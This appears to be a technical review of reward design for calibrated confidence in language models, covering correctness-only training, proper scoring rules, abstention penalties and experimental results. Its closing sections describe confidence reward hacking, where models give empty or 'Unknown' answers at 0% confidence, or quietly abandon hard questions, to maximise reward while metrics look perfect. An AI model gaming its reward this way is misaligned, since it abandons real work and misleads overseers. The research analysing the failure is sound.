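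Token probabilities are also inflated when the model reasons before answering. Damani and colleagues note that their model usually reached an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens already had high probability when the model wrote them out.

### Stated confidence earns nothing

The reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states. A right answer earns 1 whether the model adds "95%" or "5%", and a wrong answer earns 0 either way.

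If the model states its confidence q after its answer y, the reward R(y) doesn't even push the figure in any direction on average. The average push on the network's parameters from the choice of q is

Σ π(q | y) R(y) ∇ ln π(q | y) = R(y) ∇ Σ π(q | y) = 0,

where π(q | y) is the probability of stating q after y, and ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The sum of the probabilities is always 1, so its rate of change is zero. A right answer reinforces whatever figure happens to follow it. Common figures get reinforced more often but by less each time, and the effects cancel.

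From the linearity argument, we can therefore predict overconfidence in how often a model gives an answer, but not how its stated confidence will change. Training can still change stated confidence, but only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the stated confidence.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who has no idea when somebody's birthday is can still guess a date and expect to earn 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than a blank earns. The paper proves that under this kind of marking, whatever the test-taker believes, the response with the highest expected score is never an abstention. At least one response must have some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always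 earns zero. If wrong answers were penalized, abstaining could score higher than guessing.

The same incentive affects how developers choose between models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a response with invented facts. A developer who picks the model with the best scores will therefore favour one that guesses.

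Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. This variation is consistent with the linear reward, which barely favours any one date when all dates are about equally likely to be right. A single example can't show that the marking caused the guessing. Damani and colleagues cite broader evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test on which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer.

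The exam argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would claim to be sure. A grader that checks only the final answer would give the same score whether or not the model added that its answer was probably wrong.

### Stated confidence before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness-only reward and measured how its stated confidence changed. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and in two-thirds of them they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA with all the needed paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

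| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training task) | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8% | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8% | 38.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 73.5% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
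| Average of the six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

After training, calibration error was lower on the training task, HotpotQA, and higher on the other tasks, but stated confidence rose on all of them. Adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of average stated confidence, as it did for the models of Leng and colleagues. This estimate was between 89% and 96% on every test before training and about 100% on every test afterwards. On HotpotQA, confidence rose by about 7 points and accuracy by 23, so the gap between them shrank. On the other tasks, confidence rose by a similar amount but average accuracy hardly changed, so the gap grew.

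After training, nearly all the stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 90% and 100%, and AUROC fell from an already poor 0.54 to 0.50. The ECE on CommonsenseQA was low, at 0.09, only because the model got 91% of those questions right. Annick Bricaud won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, but when Damani and colleagues asked who had won it, the base model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence and the trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence.

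A base model can have an ECE of 0.53 even though pretraining tends to produce good calibration. That calibration concerns token probabilities and, for short answers, answer frequencies, while this ECE measures the calibration of the confidence figures the model writes. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting which figures people write after similar answers. If those figures are usually high, a model can give "0.95" exactly the right token probability even though only 40% of its own answers are right. Damani and colleagues didn't report the base model's token probabilities or answer frequencies on HotpotQA, so their results don't show whether either was well calibrated.

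The increase on other tasks is weaker evidence of damage than it looks, because the two models were prompted for their confidence differently. The base model was prompted to analyse its confidence and state it along with the answer. The trained model finished its response first, and an appended sentence then prompted it for a number from 0 to 100. When the trained model was instead prompted to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40.

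Three further training runs also showed smaller increases or none.

| Starting model and training task | Accuracy on training task | ECE on training task | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |

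Calibration error on the training task fell a lot where accuracy rose a lot, but not for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy barely changed. Correctness-only training therefore seems to preserve or slightly increase existing strong overconfidence, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

### Measurements of frontier models

The best-known measurements of stated confidence in leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with known answers and asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two aren't interchangeable.

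The first models tested on *Humanity's Last Exam* typically had calibration errors above 80 points and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. By November 2026, most of the best models on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had much lower errors. For comparison, the last column below shows the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | If it always stated 100% |
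|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, as it did on HotpotQA. The third model's error is close to what it would be if the model claimed certainty on every question. The second model is equally accurate but has an error of 20, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain the third model's overconfidence.

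The way the questions were chosen exaggerates the overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, and newer models probably share some of the older ones' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence, because confident right answers get marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

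Results on other tests are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models by Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the models, 0.103, despite its error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. The only human tester got 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the tester's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

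*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found differences between developers when it tested models from six labs on questions that required finding evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across all six labs, models stated more than 80% confidence for 120 of 167 wrong answers and less than 50% for only 15.

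Overconfidence was far greater on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% every time. Its estimates could still have helped a mathematician decide which problems to give it first, because they ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80% to 89%, compared with two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%.

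These measurements all test finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training caused the overconfidence. A stated confidence of 98% could come from the figures that people write in pretraining text, from reward models that give higher scores to responses stating high confidence, or from correctness-only training that failed to remove overconfidence the model already had. The differences between labs could also come from any stage, including training that rewards calibrated confidence. Separating these causes would require testing the same model after each stage, with the same questions and the same request for confidence.

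## How to build a reward for stated confidence

A correctness-only reward ignores the model's stated confidence, and the obvious fix is to make the reward depend on it. Nobody can observe the model's true chance p of being right on a particular question, so the reward has to use the grader's verdict c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proper scoring rule needs only c and the stated confidence.

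The table lists five designs, with q for the stated confidence. In all of them the grader marks only the answer.

| What the reward acts on | Reward | What the model samples | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | ln q if right, ln(1 − q) if wrong | a figure, after a fixed answer | the choice of figure |
| Answer and confidence | c − (q − c)² | reasoning, answer and figure | all three |
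| Answer or abstention | 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −t/(1 − t) if wrong | an answer or "I don't know" | the whole response |
| Probabilities of the figures | minus the average of (c − figure)² over the figures the model might write | the answer | the probability of each figure |
| Probabilities of the answers | c − probability of the sampled answer | one of several set answers | the probability of each answer |

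### Training on estimated accuracies

Before anyone used such rewards, researchers estimated how often a model was right and trained it to write that number. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an early example, set the target for each question to the model's average accuracy on similar questions.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that group averages treat all the questions in a group as equivalent. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of a group and 30% on the other half. The target for every question is then 60%, and a model that learns to write 60% each time is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

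Other researchers estimate a separate target for each question by sampling many responses. This takes more computation and adds noise. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, an estimate from ten samples has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) add in *Rewarding Doubt* that a model trained on such targets can't become better calibrated than the targets.

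Fine-tuning the model to write "100%" after its right answers and "0%" after its wrong ones would avoid the need for the estimates, but users would see only extreme figures. Cross-entropy trains the model to match the frequencies of its targets, so on questions with a 70% chance of success, it would learn to write "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" the other three. The token probability of "100%" would be calibrated, but the stated confidence would not. Cross-entropy treats "70%" as just another wrong token, whereas a scoring rule uses its numerical value.

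### Scoring the confidence and holding the answer fixed

Bani-Harouni and colleagues apply the log score to the stated confidence and nothing else. Training on a question goes as follows.

1. The model answers the question.
2. The grader marks the answer. For trivia questions, it accepts an answer whose word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a set threshold.
3. The model receives the question and its own answer as fixed text, and samples a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence.
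4. The reward is ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong, where q is the number divided by 10.
5. PPO updates the model on the confidence tokens alone.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward for stating q is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, for the same reason that cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the text's. Training updates to the stated confidence don't cancel out on average, as they would under a correctness-only reward, because the reward here also depends on the confidence stated.

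The log of zero is undefined, so the method clips q to lie between 0.001 and 0.999. A wrong answer stated at full confidence then costs 6.9 instead of infinity, compared with 2.3 for a wrong answer at 90%. (The formula in the paper's appendix clips the wrong side for wrong answers and would still take the log of zero at full confidence, so anyone copying the method should use the description in the main text.)

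The clipping and the coarse scale leave a small bias towards caution at the top. With only eleven figures to choose from, a model does better stating 100% than 90% only if

p ln(0.999/0.9) > (1 − p) ln(0.1/0.001),

which requires p to be above about 97.8%. Under the Brier score the switch would come at 95%, halfway between the two figures. At p = 95%, the log reward averages −0.22 for stating 90% and −0.35 for stating 100%.

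Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 to any response in the wrong format. Without such a penalty, a model could avoid a bad score by not stating a usable confidence figure. They also trained a version for questions with several correct answers that states a separate confidence after each answer it lists.

Holding the answer fixed removes any incentive to choose answers that are easy to score well on. The answers can still change, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the stated confidence, although accuracy changed little in the experiments. The method also can't improve the answers, so a developer who wants a more accurate model has to train for accuracy separately, and may then need to train the confidence again.

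### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues combine the two goals in a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1, all in one response. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence:

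reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer with stated confidence q therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The training update covers the whole response, so the model's analysis of uncertainty can also improve.

The average reward for an answer with a chance p of being right is

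p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p, so the average reward is highest, at p², when the model reports the true chance that its answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average at p = 20% | Average at p = 50% | Average at p = 90% |
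|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | **0.04** | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.05 | **0.25** | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.45 | 0.09 | **0.81** |

The correctness term c is essential when the reward is also used to train the answer. With the Brier score alone, a model that truthfully states its probability p of being correct gets an average reward of −p(1 − p). This is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, so an answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, would get the same reward as one that is certainly right. Adding c raises the average by p, to p², which increases steadily from 0 to 1 as p does. Other bounded scoring rules can replace the Brier score, but with the log score, which is unbounded, the combined reward can favour wrong answers.

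RLCR changes how much reward a model gains from better accuracy. With a correctness-only reward, raising the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, if the model states its confidence honestly, going from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The model therefore has less incentive to find a better guess on questions where all its guesses are poor.

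The method calibrates the model's stated confidence but not how often it gives each answer. The three plausible answers to the earlier question have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being right. If the model states these chances as its confidence, the answers earn average rewards of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. If it gives them with probabilities a, b and c, its average reward is 0.25a + 0.09b + 0.04c, which is again linear and highest when a is 100%. A fully trained model would therefore state 50% confidence in the first answer but give it every time, so its answer frequency would be as overconfident as with a correctness-only reward.

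### Penalties tied to a confidence threshold

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 telling the model when to decline. Each question includes a threshold t and a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

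This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold. A model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question has the following incentives.

| Threshold t | Score for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | −3 | −0.6 | abstain |
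| 0.9 | −9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used this scoring as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and rewarded the response accordingly. The model didn't learn to use the threshold. On competition problems, it refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it refused too many even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal.

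Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. The penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t), which is 99 points at t = 0.99 and infinite when averaged over all thresholds. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the threshold scores best by abstaining whenever it could be wrong. Once it abstains on nearly everything, it has few chances to learn to answer when t is low.

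One solution is to remove the threshold t from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence q. A fixed rule then treats the answer as given if q is at least t and as withheld otherwise, so the reward can be calculated at every threshold at once and averaged.

The average needs weights, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. Multiplying every score by 2(1 − t) turns the reward for a right answer into 2(1 − t) and the penalty for a wrong one into 2t, while abstaining still earns 0. An answer with confidence q counts at all thresholds from 0 up to q, so the averages are

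right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²,
wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Wu and colleagues derive the same formula from slightly different scores. They give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This adds 2t − 1 to each of the weighted scores above, which doesn't change the result because 2t − 1 averages zero over all thresholds.

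The derivation also shows why the reward is proper. At each threshold t, counting the answer raises the model's expected reward if p is above t and lowers it if p is below t. Only a report of q = p leads to the right decision at every threshold. Suppose p is 0.6 and the model reports 0.9. Its answer then counts at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, where withholding it would have been better. The weighted expected loss at each threshold is 2(t − p), and integrating this from 0.6 to 0.9 gives (q − p)² = 0.09, the same loss from misreporting as before.

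RLCR can thus be read as training a model for users who differ in how much risk they accept, with a particular weight on each level of risk. It applies the link between scoring rules and decisions from forecasting theory to a training reward. The same trained model can serve all of these users. For example, a developer can show every answer in a quiz app and withhold answers with stated confidence below 95% in a medical app.

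Other weights give other rules. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, with weights proportional to 1/[t(1 − t)]. To keep the total finite, they left out thresholds within a small distance ε of either end. The resulting reward is

ln(q/ε) / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] for a right answer, and
ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] for a wrong one,

with q clipped between ε and 1 − ε. This is the log score with a built-in bonus for being right, rescaled so that right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. With ε = 0.001, for instance, a wrong answer loses 0.33 at 90% confidence and a full point at 99.9%. Under RLCR it loses 0.81 and 0.998, so the step from "fairly sure" to "certain" costs much less there.

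Wu and colleagues tested a third source of confidence that needs no special reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will get. The critic's loss is squared error, which for a right-or-wrong reward amounts to the Brier score. Its value at the last token can therefore serve as a confidence estimate, though the model itself never states it. Wu and colleagues also extended the method to individual steps of a solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. The steps weren't graded, so training had to rely on whether the final answer was right.

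### Stating the penalty in the test question

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a model trained to abstain can score lower than one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with "open-rubric" evaluations, which add the scoring scheme to each question in existing benchmarks.

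For example, if the penalty stated in the question is 3 points per error, the threshold is 75%. In general, a penalty of L gives a threshold of t = L/(1 + L). An equivalent scheme gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −L. Kalai and colleagues prefer the second scheme because its incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining receives 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

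Exams have long penalised wrong answers, and some benchmarks for language models do too, but telling the model the penalty before it answers is new. The right penalty depends on the use, since a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust its caution to match, and a model that is too confident or too cautious for real use may outscore a more suitable one. With a stated penalty, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

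The proposal was tested on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four frontier models, to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple technique against hallucination. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score without and with this technique.

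| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Ordinary accuracy makes the technique look harmful for all four models, even though it reduces their errors. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it helps all four. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy just from being told that wrong answers carried no penalty, which suggests it had been withholding guesses that would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test.

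The gains in the middle column don't show that accuracy scoring can reward abstention. When errors carry no penalty, the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the technique with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The original technique also improved every model's score under a hidden penalty of 1, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28, for example. The penalty changes which system wins even when it is hidden, but stating it lets models adapt. GPT-5 without the technique scored 0.18 when it was told about the penalty.

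The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, unlike the small model that Wu and colleagues trained with thresholds in the prompt. But the four still didn't abstain enough. Without the technique, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a threshold, which makes open-rubric questions less like ordinary use. The scheme also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not hedged replies such as "I would guess 1912", which a confidence reward could score directly.

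### Scoring the model's own probabilities

The methods that reward a stated confidence must first sample it, and a single sample gives a noisy estimate of how to change the model. If the model can state only a few confidence values, a developer can instead calculate the average reward over all of them.

This is how ConfTuner works. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer. The text then continues with "Confidence:", and the method reads the probability πᵢ that the model gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100, rescaled to add up to 1. The loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is

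Σ πᵢ (c − i/100)².

Gradient descent lowers the loss by shifting probability between the confidence values, without reinforcement learning. The loss doesn't reward changing the answer. The method also works with a coarser scale from 0 to 9.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average loss is

Σ πᵢ (p − i/100)² + p(1 − p).

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the figure closest to p. For p = 0.667, the model should always write "67".

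The loss is linear in the token probabilities, like the improper linear score, and so also concentrates them on one token. This is intended here, because the user sees the figure but not its probability. The loss penalises the spread of the figures as well as the error in their average. When p is 0.7, the earlier model that writes "100" seven times in ten and "0" the other three has a tokenized Brier score of 0.42, even though its figures average 70. Always writing "70" gives a score of 0.21.

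A reinforcement learner that sampled one confidence figure and received minus its squared error as the reward would have the same objective as ConfTuner. ConfTuner avoids sampling noise by computing the average squared error exactly, which is feasible only because there are 101 possible figures. It can't train, as RLCR does, a written analysis of uncertainty that comes before the figure, because there are too many possible analyses to sum over.

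The remaining construction calibrates the probabilities of the answers themselves, and it suits models that choose from a fixed list. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, consider a system that routes letters from courts to the right unit of a public legal office. The model gives each unit a probability, samples one, and learns only whether that unit was right. They describe a reward from an open reimplementation of a commercial system's training method:

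reward = c − q(a),

where q(a) is the probability the model gave to the sampled answer a. In the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, each update is the reward times the gradient of ln q(a). Write c(a) for the verdict that each possible answer would get. The average update is then

Σ q(a) [c(a) − q(a)] ∇ ln q(a) = Σ [c(a) − q(a)] ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [q(a) − c(a)]².

The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the answers. On average, training therefore follows the Brier gradient at half its size, even though it uses the verdict on only one answer at a time.

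If one answer is right 70% of the time and another 30%, and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the first and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for the second. Training therefore shifts probability to the first answer. Once the model gives them 70% and 30%, both average rewards are zero and the probabilities stop changing. A reward for correctness alone would keep raising the first answer's probability until it reached 100%.

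The result depends on treating the reward as a fixed number during each update. The average reward is zero at 70% and 30%, and reaches its maximum of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 at 60% and 40%. A developer who let the gradient flow through the q(a) in the reward, or who picked the version of the model with the highest average reward, would get a model that is underconfident by ten points.

Choosing an answer by sampling from calibrated probabilities lowers accuracy, as in the example with three answers. A deployed system should therefore choose the most probable answer and report its probability.

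Antunes and colleagues know the right answer to every training example, so they train their own model by applying the log and Brier scores directly to all the probabilities instead of using this reward. This leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. The reward is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right. It is harder to apply to a model that reasons at length before answering, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it.

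## How confidence rewards fail in training

When the answer is fixed, a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence. But reinforcement learning can also change the answer, and some algorithms rescale the rewards before updating the model. Either can cause training to fail even when the rule is proper.

### When a wrong answer pays more

If the reward is only the Brier or log score, any wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns the maximum reward of zero. Damani and colleagues tested this with a model they had trained on HotpotQA using a reward for correctness only. They trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward, applied to the whole response. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell from 63% to zero while its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0.

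Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. A bonus for right answers can prevent it, but only if the bonus is large enough. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns on average

W(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

For the model to gain from better answers, W must rise with p. Its derivative is

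W′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)].

The bracket is the effect of slightly changing the stated confidence while the chance of being right stays the same. Under a proper rule the average reward is at its maximum there, so the bracket is zero and

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

A better answer therefore raises the expected reward exactly when a right answer gets more reward than a wrong one at the confidence the model honestly states. As the stated confidence q increases, the reward f for a right answer rises and the reward g for a wrong answer falls, so the gap between them is smallest at q = 0. A developer only has to check that a right answer stated with almost no confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence.

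For a bonus of 1 minus k times the Brier score, the gap is

1 − k(1 − p)² + kp² = 1 − k + 2kp.

At p = 0 the gap is 1 − k, so any weight up to 1 meets the condition. RLCR, the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, uses a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 2, the honest average reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. For a bonus of 1 plus the log score, the gap is 1 + ln[p/(1 − p)], which falls without limit as p approaches zero, and the honest average reward is negative whenever p is below about 0.65.

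| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus, Brier weight 1 | Bonus, Brier weight 2 | Bonus, log weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Wrong on purpose, 0% stated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wherever an entry is negative, the model gets more reward by giving up. Because f − g grows with p, W is convex, so its maximum over any interval is at an endpoint. The best policy is therefore either to try as hard as possible or to be wrong every time. Giving up only partly, for instance by answering properly half the time, does no better.

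Damani and colleagues give the exact condition for replacing the Brier score with another bounded rule. The correctness bonus must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence. Every bounded rule meets this condition with a large enough bonus, but a bonus of 1 may be too small. Twice the Brier score, for example, needs a bonus of at least 2.

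An unlimited penalty can also be harmless. Tan and colleagues describe a "Brier-log hybrid" that gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, yet the reward passes the test because right and wrong answers both score zero at q = 0, and a right answer scores higher than a wrong one at every confidence above that. The log score fails because it also has an unlimited penalty for right answers stated with almost no confidence.

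Rewards built by averaging penalties over confidence thresholds pass automatically, because an answer with 0% confidence doesn't count at any threshold and so earns zero whether it is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes is one of these, possibly with one constant added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong answers.

### Giving up on the harder questions

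Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain math problems. HotpotQA supplies the sources needed for each answer, while HotpotQA-Modified removes two sources at random, so the model sometimes has to rely on its own knowledge. They also tested some of the rewards on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the results largely matched the theory.

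With the Brier or log score as the only reward, accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four datasets. The table shows the small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy with a correctness-only reward and with three combined rewards.

| Test questions | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 | Brier weight 2 | Log weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
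| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

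On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the Brier reward at weight 2 lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The log reward caused a larger loss at every difficulty level, as expected from its higher threshold. By the last training step, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The threshold alone doesn't predict where hacking will occur. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on the easy questions, which it could have got right 53% of the time, slightly above the Brier reward's threshold of 50%. On BigMath, the same reward barely changed accuracy on hard problems, although that accuracy was only 32%, below the threshold. This may be because a model that can't distinguish hard problems from easy ones has to give up on all of them or none. Trying earns more reward than giving up on BigMath as a whole, where the model's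 accuracy on most problems is well above the threshold, but not on DeepMath. In HotpotQA-Modified, the missing sources are visible, which makes it easier to give up selectively.

Accuracy can also hide some of the hacking. The model may nearly always solve some of the hard BigMath problems and almost never solve many others. Giving up on the ones it almost never solves would barely lower accuracy, but it could harm training, because a model can't learn to solve problems it has stopped attempting. Tan and colleagues warn that developers may overlook selective hacking if overall accuracy is still rising. Calibration measures won't reveal it either, since a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The share of abstentions and non-answers at each level of difficulty is a better warning sign.

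Damani and colleagues found reward hacking under the log reward only in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a random process with five outcomes, and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. With the log reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. But when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, it reached 59.5% accuracy with the log reward and 62.1% with the Brier reward.

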